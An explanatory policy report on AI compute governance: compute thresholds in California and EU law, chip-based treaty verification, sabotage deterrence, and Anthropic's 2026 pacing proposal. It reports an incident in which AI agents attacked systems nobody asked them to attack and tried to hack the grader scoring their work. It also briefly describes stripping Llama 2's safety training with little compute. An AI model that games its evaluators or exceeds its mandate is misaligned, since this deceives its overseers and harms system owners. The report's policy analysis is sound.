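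Distillation can speed this up. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how a developer could train a large "teacher" model, then use it to train a "student" model that is nearly as capable but stays below 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission also classify models by benchmarks and other signs of ability, but SB 53 has no similar provision.

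Developers also train models further after the main training run. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to ignore this later training, which usually took about 1% as much compute as the main run. That was reasonable then, but reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, has since become much more important. In January 2025 DeepSeek used it to turn V3 into R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 even though V3's training run was small. Ball notes that many thresholds would have missed reasoning models that were plainly at the frontier.

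California's broader count helps here, because SB 53 applies to a developer that spends 8 × 10²⁵ operations on the main run and 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. But neither law counts the compute that a finished model uses to answer questions, and a model can often do better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. In *Beyond Training* (2026), Ansari describes an ability that would normally take 10²⁶ training operations but might take only 10²⁴ if the model did much more work on each answer. Regulators cannot simply add this extra compute to the training total, because customers choose how much of it to pay for and the amount used grows every day.

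At the same time, a fixed threshold will catch more models as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. Raising the threshold would spare some harmless models but miss more of the capable models trained with less compute.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) discusses thresholds based on a company's revenue or spending instead. California's earlier safety bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, included a threshold of $100 million in training costs, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Ball would regulate companies rather than models, partly because companies now update their models almost weekly. This would bring a large developer's small models under the rules. A revenue test alone would miss a well-funded start-up that had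 not sold anything yet, so there is a good case for combining it with a compute or spending test.

### Why thresholds do little against misuse

A training-compute threshold suits safety oversight because only a few companies train the largest models. People who misuse AI are far more numerous and seldom train a large model themselves.

Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's openly released Llama 2 chat models with a single GPU and less than $200, according to Sastry and colleagues. The altered model then answered most harmful requests. By the formula, the largest Llama 2 model took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations to train, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold.

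The 400-billion-parameter model is above that threshold, so its developer would have to test it and reduce the risks. But if the developer released the weights, a criminal could download them, fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards, and run it on rented chips. The fine-tuning would use too little compute to attract a regulator's attention.

Executive Order 14110 set a separate, lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because such models might help design weapons. A separate threshold is sensible for a specialised danger that officials can name in advance, but it would not stop a general chatbot from writing scam messages.

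Preventing misuse therefore requires other tools, such as checks on cloud customers, monitoring by companies that host models, and ordinary criminal law. Ball thinks criminal law is not enough by itself. If an AI system helped commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to investigate each one, while the developer might have little duty to prevent the next. Thresholds can still help indirectly, because governments can learn from tests of the largest models which abilities cheaper models will soon have. That gives banks or hospitals some time to prepare.

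California's legislature acknowledged in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation.

### Strict abroad, permissive at home

Someone who wants a large American lead can consistently support tight limits on chips for China and oppose compute rules in the United States, because slowing American developers would shrink that lead. In January 2025 the Trump administration revoked Biden's reporting requirements but kept the chip controls on China. A supporter of safety oversight would have nearly the opposite priorities, since American companies were training most of the strongest models.

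Dean Ball, who later advised the Trump White House and now works at OpenAI, makes a more detailed case for treating the two differently. He thinks the export controls worked reasonably well by denying a rival something it needed, though they may backfire by encouraging China to make its own chips. But he says it would be "senseless" to deny compute to the domestic economy.

Ball thinks that, without denial, the main domestic use of hardware controls would be to monitor what chips compute and block harmful uses. This could ease the burden on developers of open models, who cannot monitor their users. But it would put a government-mandated security flaw in every advanced AI chip, and at worst a back door for surveillance. Ball points to Chinese hackers who got into American telephone networks partly through systems the government had required for wiretaps. He also expects people would move their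 work to uncontrolled hardware.

This is a strong argument against monitoring inside chips, but it does not apply to SB 53 or the AI Act. Their thresholds need no special hardware, because developers calculate their total training compute and report it. Ball objects to those laws because they regulate models instead of companies. He accepts some rules for data centres, such as faster building permits in return for better security.

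Denying chips to domestic buyers could also affect fewer of them than Ball assumes. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield suggests that developers should get the newest chips only if they accept safety oversight. This would not affect hospitals and most software companies, but someone would have to decide which buyers count as frontier developers. SB 27 would go further by restricting how American companies use chips they already own. Its supporters want to slow the research that produces stronger models, so for them limiting compute at home is the whole purpose. Mowshowitz endorses the bill but says he would not have done so a year earlier.

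Ball proposes that private bodies, licensed by the government, certify developers that volunteer for inspection. Certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. California has adopted a weaker version, in which courts can consider a voluntary audit but not treat it as conclusive. Both schemes are limited by their reliance on volunteers, because the developer that most needs inspection may be the least willing to ask for it.

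### Surveillance and concentrated power

Sastry and colleagues, who generally favour compute governance, share some of Ball's worries. Much of people's work, politics and private life now takes place on computers, so records of computing can reveal a great deal about them. Records of training runs can also expose trade secrets or help a rival country estimate what it needs to copy a model. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) warn in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that hardware designed to monitor the largest models could also be used to spy on individuals.

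A government that decides who may use large clusters could use that power to favour its friends or silence its critics, and big companies could lobby it to keep out new competitors. The danger is small when a developer only has to publish a report, but greater under a law like SB 27, in which officials would move the limits over time.

Sastry and colleagues propose five safeguards:

- leave out consumer hardware, small-scale AI computing and chips not meant for AI;
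- collect as little private information as possible and protect it well;
- use compute controls only for harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards;
- review the rules and thresholds at least once a year;
- limit officials' powers in law, with court review, internal inspectors, protection for whistleblowers and public reports.

Exempting ordinary computers has little downside, since AI chips for data centres were only about one in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022. SB 53 follows several of these principles. It covers only very large training runs, protects whistleblowers and requires a yearly review. It also relies on public reports, so the state holds fewer secrets that could be stolen, but a company can leave out details that it would have given a regulator in confidence.

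Exempting small-scale computing protects privacy, but it also leaves out the hardware that people will use to run dangerous models as those models get cheaper. Sastry and colleagues accept this drawback. They want society to use the large, supervised clusters to develop defences against dangerous abilities before those abilities spread to unsupervised machines.

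## Chips that could verify a treaty between rival states

The EU and California rely on developers to report how much compute they use. A government can check such figures at home with court orders, whistleblowers and fines, but it can't rely on these in a rival state. If the United States and China agreed to stop training models above a certain size, each would want proof that the other had stopped, but neither would want to reveal its own models. Some researchers propose getting this proof from a small second processor, sealed in with each AI chip, that would record what the chip does and authenticate the record.

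### How the device would work

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. ARIA, a British research funding agency, commissioned their three-part report. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering, and another part, by Aarne and Petrie, covers treaties.

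The "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre, so all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through it. It signs statements with a secret key that never leaves the device. Outsiders can check the signature to confirm which device signed a statement and that nobody has altered it since. A lab could therefore prove that a model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train without revealing the exact number, the code or the data.

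A sealed enclosure surrounds both processors and their memory. The simpler kind is tamper-evident, so an inspector can see if somebody has opened it. The stronger kind responds to an attack. For example, its walls might contain a fine conducting mesh whose electrical resistance changes if somebody drills through. The device then erases its secret key and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses. Petrie and his colleagues would keep this trigger separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely.

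A FlexHEG can either prove claims or enforce rules. If it only proves claims, the owner can run anything but may have to explain refusing to show what they ran. If it enforces rules, the device blocks forbidden work, such as training above a limit. It might also stop working unless the owner installs an approved update every three months.

Neither version would do much against misuse, because a chip cannot detect whether a user searching for flaws in a bank's software wants to repair or exploit them.

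### Checking a training run

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a lab wants to show that its new model complies. Petrie and Aarne sketch a way to count the operations across a whole cluster:

1. The lab switches every chip off and on again, which clears its memory. Each guarantee processor sets its count to zero.
2. While the chip works, its guarantee processor counts the operations, for example by reading the chip's own performance counters.
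3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches a log. The log lists every chip whose work contributed to the data and the latest count for each.
4. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own log. If a chip is already there, it keeps the higher count.
5. When the finished model leaves the cluster, a guarantee processor adds up the log and signs a certificate.

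The log keeps a separate count for each chip to avoid counting work twice. Say chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If they exchanged only a running total, chip A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, when the true figure is 3,000. A log covering a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

The lab could try to cheat by stopping just below the limit, saving the half-trained model and feeding it into a freshly restarted cluster as if it were ordinary data. To prevent this, the guarantee processors would record a digital fingerprint of all data entering the cluster. The lab could use the data only after an auditor confirmed that it was what the lab claimed, or after a waiting period. With a three-month wait, a lab that wanted to reach 10²⁷ operations in ten instalments would need about two and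 a half years. These rules would also burden honest labs, which would have to show an auditor their training data or work with old data.

The chip could also misreport its own work, so the guarantee processor would repeat a random sample of the calculations and compare the answers. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to have about as much computing power as one of the 192 main computing units in an Nvidia Blackwell chip.

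The count would still miss some computing work. If a lab generated a million practice problems and discarded most of them, the log would not include the computing used to make the discarded ones. As algorithms improved, labs could also train more capable models without exceeding the treaty's limit, as with any compute threshold.

### Hardware for one state and hardware for a treaty

American officials could use the same device to enforce export controls. For example, they might require it on chips going to Malaysia and have it report whether a Chinese company was using them. Aarne and Petrie point out that such a device could work even if other countries did not trust it. Washington would have to trust it, but a Malaysian buyer could accept the terms or go without the chips. Openness might help sales by reassuring customers, but enforcement would not depend on it.

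To verify a treaty, a device must be credible to people who suspect its makers. Chinese officials would have to believe what American chips reported about American training runs. They would also have to believe that the devices in their own data centres were not being used to spy on them and could not be shut down remotely. American officials would need the same assurances about China's chips.

| | Export-control device | Treaty device |
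|---|---|---|
| Who designs it | The chipmaker, to American requirements; the design can stay secret | Rival states together, or each supplies parts that check the other's; the design is open |
| Who holds the keys that approve updates | The chipmaker or a US agency | Several states, all or most of which must sign |
| Whose chips it covers | Exports to buyers that Washington distrusts | Large AI data centres in every member state, including the United States |
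| Who sees the data | The exporter and BIS | The chip's owner sees everything; other states see only signed claims |
| Who can disable a chip | A US agency, if the design allows it | Nobody, or several states acting together |

Whoever holds the keys that approve updates can change the rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a small group of major states should all have to sign any new rule, so that each could veto it. A majority could renew the existing rules, so that no single state could shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign.

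A treaty could require a regularly renewed licence for each chip to keep running, and let any one of several major states sign it. Those states could then switch a chip off only if they all refused to sign. Alternatively, the treaty could give each bloc control of the licences for much of the other's computing power. A state that was falling behind could then use a system meant to verify restraint as leverage, demanding that the leader slow down or share its technology.

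### Earning a rival's trust

Companies design commercial security chips quickly, to protect against thieves and hackers, and seldom publish all the details. Aarne and Petrie doubt that rival states would rely on such designs for long. Even a published design might not satisfy them, because a clever engineer can hide a weakness in it. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of doing this with two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG.

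For enclosures, their preferred remedy is for rival states to design them together and justify every choice. Researchers can check software and chip layouts with mathematical methods, but they have no comparable way to prove that an enclosure resists drilling. If the states could not agree to design one together, each bloc could build its own and put one inside the other. Duplicating parts this way might raise the cost of the security features from 5% of the chip's price to 10%.

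A sound design is useless if the factory builds something else, so Aarne and Petrie would have staff from each bloc watch production and would assign finished devices to test laboratories and customers at random. The laboratories would test a random sample, perhaps 1 device in 1,000, and compare detailed images of some of those devices with the design.

Suppose somebody has slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production. Each has a 99.9% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that all of them escape is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The laboratories therefore have a 63% chance of sampling at least one. The chance depends heavily on the number of compromised devices:

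| Compromised devices | Chance of sampling at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 30,000 | Almost 100% |

Training a model with 10²⁶ operations in three months would take about 30,000 H100s, so random testing is a good defence against large secret training runs. It is a poor defence against theft, since a spy might need only one compromised device to copy a model. The figures also assume that a laboratory recognises every compromised device it tests. If it missed half of them, the 63% would fall to 39%.

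Devices also need inspection after they leave the factory, and a determined owner can fool inspectors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that they smuggled servers to China and left dummies in their place, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers attached. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Inspectors therefore have to check that the machines work, as well as count boxes and read labels.

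### Problems that engineers have not solved

The enclosure is the weakest part. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably break into the best ones available today, though nobody outside government knows what it would cost per device. In 2025 only four commercial products, from IBM and Private Machines, had the highest rating under the main American standard for security hardware. Engineers would have to adapt that kind of protection to AI chips, which can each give off 1,200 watts of heat. Air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure to cool them, and each opening is a possible way in for an attacker. Chips also break, and opening the enclosure to repair one looks much like an attack.

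Attackers may be able to compromise a device without opening its enclosure. In voltage glitching, a common method, they disturb the power supply just as the device checks the signature on new software, which can make it accept a forgery. Designers have defences, such as repeating the check several times, but attackers keep finding flaws in secure processors.

A treaty can tolerate some of these flaws if it uses the devices only to prove claims. Breaking one enclosure is much easier than breaking 30,000 without leaving a mark that a surprise inspection would find. Devices that enforce the treaty need much stronger protection, because a state that had openly decided to violate it would not care about leaving marks.

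In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) drew on the literature and 18 expert interviews, and found plausible ways to overcome every obstacle they identified. They still expect states could get around both built-in features and attached devices until research makes substantial progress. Open problems include how to confirm that a scan of a finished chip matches the published design, and how to tell from the traffic between chips that a cluster did only the work its owner declared.

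### Alternatives and how long they would take

FlexHEG is one of several approaches that Baker and his colleagues would combine. They describe six layers of checks: security features built into chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. Each layer could in principle catch a violation that the others missed. The last three need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal or frightened those people are.

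Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately if governments let them in. The table gives the researchers' published estimates.

| Method | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | None, if governments agree (Scher and Thiergart) |
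| Timing checks, video tours and surprise demands to send back a chip, for export controls | About a year (Avellar and Grunewald) |
| Tamper-evident enclosures | 1 to 3 years (Petrie and Aarne) |
| A FlexHEG added to existing chips | Less than two years to design and test one version, before installation (Scher and Thiergart); 2 to 4 years to deployment, if it fits modern hardware easily (Petrie and Aarne) |
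| A FlexHEG built into new chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years until they displace older chips in frontier work (Petrie and Aarne) |

The longest estimate adds together two delays. Chipmakers would need one to four years to put the device in all their leading designs, and older chips would then remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If chipmakers started in December 2026, both delays would be over between 2030 and 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027 so that the devices would be in the data centres companies planned to build this decade. That now looks out of reach, since in April 2026 Ansari still classed FlexHEG as needing research and development. Money is a smaller obstacle. Petrie and Aarne think an outside group could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million, and the higher figure would buy about 3,000 H200s.

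Network taps would not require redesigning the AI chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway device that captures a cluster's network traffic for later checking. As the title suggests, the device is meant to work without a processor that both sides trust. The design is still schematic.

Another way to avoid trusting the chips is to account for their time. A data centre declares everything its chips did, and inspectors rerun a sample of the declared work on a small cluster that both sides trust. If the results match, inspectors need only check whether the unexplained hours are enough for a forbidden run. If 5% of the hours at a site with 10,000 H100s are unexplained, performing 10²⁶ operations in those hours would take about 16 years at 40% utilisation. At a site with a million H100s, it would take about two months, so a treaty could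 tolerate only a smaller share of unexplained hours at larger sites.

Scher and Thiergart also favour a cruder method, limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

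These methods apply only to chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of treaty proposals and found that the proposals focus mostly on supervising known data centres and less on finding hidden ones. They think supervision could succeed, because inspectors who were still unsure could have the site's power cut. Governments could also keep track of new chips while so few factories make them. Finding existing chips is harder, and it gets harder as better algorithms let smaller clusters do dangerous things.

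### Deterrence by sabotage

States also need a reason to keep a treaty. Aarne and Petrie built a simple model in which two states can cooperate or race. They conclude that an agreement could last if breaking it first gives a state no more than a 75% chance of winning the race, racing carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and each side values victory only about 1.5 times as much as the present balance of power.

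Suppose, using invented values, that the present balance is worth 1, victory 1.5, defeat 0 and a catastrophe −1. With a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 75% chance of victory otherwise, breaking the agreement is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.1, or about 0.91, slightly less than the 1 from keeping it. If victory were worth 2, breaking the agreement would be worth 1.25 and it would collapse. Fast detection helps because it reduces the advantage of moving first. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that uses chips only to prove claims may last longer than one that uses them to enforce rules. If one state secretly found a way around enforced rules, its rivals' chips would still be restricted.

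In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose relying on threats instead. They argue that militaries want the abilities a moratorium would forbid, and that a treaty without verification would be "toothless". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm supports the Chip Security Act. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

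"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that states will sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating the world with AI or losing control of it. An attacker might start by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort bomb it. If every government expects this, none has much reason to try for dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the situation between the superpowers.

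Chip denial supports this deterrent, since terrorists and small pariah states may not respond to threats. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore want governments to monitor shipments, keep inventories and use features that show where chips are. They also reject the view that companies should sell chips to anyone who can pay, including adversaries. But their argument is hard to reconcile with Jake Sullivan's aim of keeping as large a lead as possible over China, because they expect no superpower to accept a large disadvantage in AI. If they are right, the more effectively chip controls hold China back, the more reason China has to attack American data centres.

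MAIM's main advantage over FlexHEG is that states do not have to wait years for new hardware or agree on its design. They would still need much of the same information, because they cannot sabotage a project they have not found and might attack a harmless one by mistake. Hendrycks and his co-authors recognise the risk of mistaken attacks and suggest that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it broke the rules. Both sides would have to trust such an inspector, as they would a guarantee processor, and a wrong verdict could start a conflict.

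### Starting with export controls

No treaty exists to create demand for FlexHEGs, so Petrie and his colleagues advise governments to create it through export rules. They suggest a path in which chipmakers first add encryption because customers worry about theft, and export rules then require stronger protection in risky countries. Engineers find and fix flaws in the devices. If a serious incident later persuades governments to negotiate, they can start with devices already in many data centres.

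Avellar and Grunewald also see export controls as a way to test methods for later agreements. Scher and Thiergart add that export controls keep chips concentrated in fewer countries, so a treaty needs the cooperation of fewer governments.

Recent policy has made this path harder. Petrie and his colleagues counted on the security conditions in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the US government has since dropped. The Chip Security Act might not require better protection against tampering until the end of 2030.

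The case against starting with export controls is that rivals may come to distrust the technology. China's internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia about back doors, and a device that could switch off a foreign customer's chips on Washington's orders would confirm its suspicions. A country that responded by making its own chips would weaken a future treaty, because its new chips would be harder to track. *The Open-Weight Paradox* similarly warns that restrictions push people towards other suppliers and larger numbers of weaker chips, which are less closely supervised.

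Self-reliance would also reduce the reward for joining. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield proposes allowing only countries with certified safety rules to import the most advanced chips, which would give a country that could make its own little incentive to join.

These drawbacks are real, but tracking devices would probably add little to the motives that repeated supply cuts have already given Beijing. The distrust could do more harm in countries like Saudi Arabia or Malaysia, which still buy American chips and might otherwise accept the same devices under a treaty.

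How much the early work helps depends on which features come first. Better seals, ways to scan chips for hidden changes, and software to count operations would help any inspector, whichever country paid for them. They could also work on Chinese chips, which a treaty would have to cover. A secret American design with a remote off switch would be nearly useless for a treaty, because China would have to reject it.

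Washington could start with sole control of the keys and share control later, since an update can change who must approve future updates. But sharing the keys would not remove a flaw hidden in the hardware. If Chinese engineers could not rule out such a flaw, the two countries would need new devices and would face another wait of several years.

An export agency has reason to keep its design secret, because smugglers would study it. BIS also has little reason to share its keys with a foreign government. People who want these devices to serve a treaty one day would therefore have to press for an open design before chipmakers start production.

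## Anthropic's 2026 proposal to slow AI and keep chips from China

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay that called for a slowdown in AI development and strict chip controls. Under his proposal, American companies would take more time over safety, the US government would keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and the two governments would try to coordinate. Neither government has agreed to limit its country's AI development, and hardware that could verify a treaty is still years away. Amodei thinks the controls would give American companies time to slow down, but his critics think they will make China less willing to coordinate.

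### Why Amodei wants to slow down

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing AI. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, because models increasingly help to build their successors. The second is an incident that alarmed him, involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the "grader" that scored their work. They did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines.

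He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He calls his proposal "pacing" and does not want companies to stop training models.

The word came from an open letter in July 2026, in which employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and stressed that they were asking for the option to slow down later. Amodei wanted companies to start slowing down now. His plan has three steps, which can overlap:

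1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, much the same access as its employees. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
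3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk endorsed the essay, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

### What the essay says about China

Amodei accepts that "global pacing will require cooperation with China" (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). But he wants the US government to deny China powerful chips and the machines that make them, and to act against smugglers and against Chinese companies that use chips abroad over the internet (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). He would also restrict distillation by Chinese companies and better protect American models from theft. He believes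 these measures, done well, would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in People's Daily, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026).

*Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that any American slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. He thinks that if American companies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead. They would then either run the risks that American companies had been trying to avoid, or avoid them and be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

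In November, Amodei (2026) restated the third step more bluntly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, saying that the United States should pursue coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He also outlined a law for American developers, with risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits. Under one of these limits, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

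### How a lead limits a slowdown

Suppose American developers are eight months ahead of Chinese ones, and both make a month's worth of progress each month. If the Americans slow to half speed, they lose half a month of their lead every month, so the Chinese catch up after 16 months. By then the Americans have made eight months' progress instead of 16, which has given safety researchers eight extra months. A gentler slowdown would last longer, but the total extra time would still equal the original lead.

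Suppose chip controls also cut Chinese progress to three-quarters its former speed. The American lead then shrinks by only a quarter of a month each month, so China catches up after 32 months and safety researchers gain 16 months. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why Amodei wants the controls and the slowdown together. With an eight-month lead, he could get his "year or two" only if something also slowed China.

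The example assumes that Chinese developers would keep their pace whatever American ones did. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues instead that an American slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from. Another essay, *America First*, is named for the possibility that the United States could pace AI alone. It opens by claiming that only one country can produce a frontier model. If Chinese developers could only follow, America could slow down for as long as it liked without losing its lead.

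Distillation seems to explain only part of China's progress, so the United States could probably slow down by more than its lead without being overtaken, but not indefinitely. Amodei's crackdown on distillation would put Chinese developers further behind at first, but those who learned to manage without American models would no longer slow down when American companies did.

### Would American companies spend the lead on safety?

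Amodei's limit is a maximum, and it does not require any company to use the time. Since 2022, American developers have had both a lead and chip controls to protect it, but they have sped up since then, as METR's estimate for Anthropic shows.

*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes what a real slowdown would require. Companies would have to agree on what counts as pacing, which could mean limits on models' abilities, computing power or the share of resources that goes into new models. Somebody would have to check compliance. The government would then have to allow the companies to coordinate, and make the agreement binding on any that refused to join. Anton Leicht thinks that a single major developer outside the agreement would leave almost as much risk as before. He also notes that the president might be able to use antitrust law to stop companies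 from coordinating at all.

President Trump dismissed the calls to slow down, saying that America was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He and Amodei both want a large lead over China, but Trump does not share Amodei's wish to use part of it to slow down.

By early December the different parts of the plan had made very different progress:

| Part of the plan | Whose agreement it needs | Position in early December 2026 |
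|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each company | Anthropic has begun; the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, encourages similar steps |
| Limits on the pace of American developers | Rival companies, and probably Congress and the president | An outline in Amodei's November essay |
| Coordination with China | Both governments | A hotline for incidents |
| Keeping chips and equipment from China | The US government and its allies | H200 sales allowed with a licence; stricter measures in the final defence bill |

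The chip measures are much closer to becoming law than any limit on American developers. As with the GAIN AI Act, the government can adopt one part of the plan and ignore the others. If it adopts only the chip measures, supporters of strategic denial will get what they want from Amodei's plan, and American developers may use the time gained to build stronger models sooner.

### Beijing's reply

Two days after the September essay, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real aim was to curb China's development and exclude it from governing AI.

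Stan also wrongly presents a remark by China's commerce ministry, about America's pursuit of "technological hegemony", as a reply to the essay. The ministry made the remark on 9 September, three days before Amodei published. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) shows that the ministry was responding to American accusations of distillation. In the same statement, the ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies and said that China was willing to hold constructive talks on AI, which the two presidents had already agreed to start.

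Chinese critics quickly noticed the tension in Amodei's plan. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology analyst, told the *Global Times* that Amodei's argument contradicts itself, because he admits that pacing needs China's cooperation but wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and models and widen America's lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked, if the United States wants China's help on safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

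Xiang is right that the two aims are in tension, but they are not strictly contradictory. Rivals can limit a shared danger while each tries to stay ahead, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with Cold War arms-control treaties. But those treaties limited both sides. Amodei proposes that both countries slow down, but he would also restrict China's chips, and he does not say what China would get in return for accepting this.

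Beijing's position may also change. Scott Singer thinks its rejection reflects the present rivalry and may soften when Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. China's minister of state security has already called for faster work on building a system to prevent and manage AI risks.

### The September hotline

Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, and the White House announced steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the hotline in a footnote to his November essay.

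The hotline shows that China will cooperate on some safety matters while American chip controls are in force, which is evidence against the claim that controls make all cooperation impossible. But taking part requires little of either country. Each can report an accident without slowing its own work, admitting inspectors or revealing how its models are built, and each benefits if the other warns it about AI agents that have escaped onto the internet.

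The controls in force that September were also looser than the ones Amodei wants. Washington had approved hundreds of thousands of H200s for China, and Chinese companies could still rent American chips abroad fairly easily. The hotline is therefore weak evidence of how Beijing would behave if Washington withheld all powerful chips, closed off rentals and then proposed a limit on training runs. Beijing's response to the defence bill and the November rule on rented chips will be better evidence, if talks on AI continue after them.

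### Chip controls as something to trade

Controls might also help secure an agreement with China. Chinese companies want better chips, so Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for a cap on training runs and inspections to enforce it.

Amodei outlined a bargain of this kind in a 2024 essay. A coalition of democracies would restrict its adversaries' access to chips, use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually even its worst adversaries would be better off if they agreed to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits". This is quite different from a mutual slowdown, because China would have to accept second place. A government that thought it could still catch up would probably refuse.

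The controls work as leverage only if Chinese leaders believe they could get them lifted by doing something specific. Western governments imposed their heaviest sanctions on Russia because it invaded Ukraine, so Russian leaders know roughly what those governments object to. China had not rejected any proposal to limit AI before the chip controls of 2022, and BIS named nothing that China could do to end them.

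Since 2025 Washington has relaxed controls in return for 15% or 25% of the sales revenue, so Beijing may reasonably conclude that it can get chips without giving up anything on AI. China's own import limits weaken American leverage further, because a government that keeps out most of the H200s it could have will not concede much for more of them. Blackwell chips might be worth more to Beijing, but the AI Overwatch Act would ban their sale to China for at least 18 months. A fixed ban would suit those who want to deny China the chips, but it would prevent the president from offering them in a negotiation.

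The US government appears to have made no public offer to trade chips for limits on AI development, and Amodei's phrase "holding the line" suggests that he does not want one soon. Someone who favours using the controls as leverage can answer that presidents change and that a frightening incident might change minds quickly. The government could then relax the controls as part of a deal, whatever its reasons for imposing them.

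That is a fair reason not to give controls away for money, but a weaker reason to tighten them now. The United States already has a great deal of economic and military power over China, so negotiations may lack trust more than leverage. Tighter controls would give negotiators more to offer but make it harder for China to believe the offer. When Washington partly lifted the controls, Effective Altruism Forum contributor alesziegler asked whether this was good or bad for humanity and found the arguments that it was "very bad" unconvincing.

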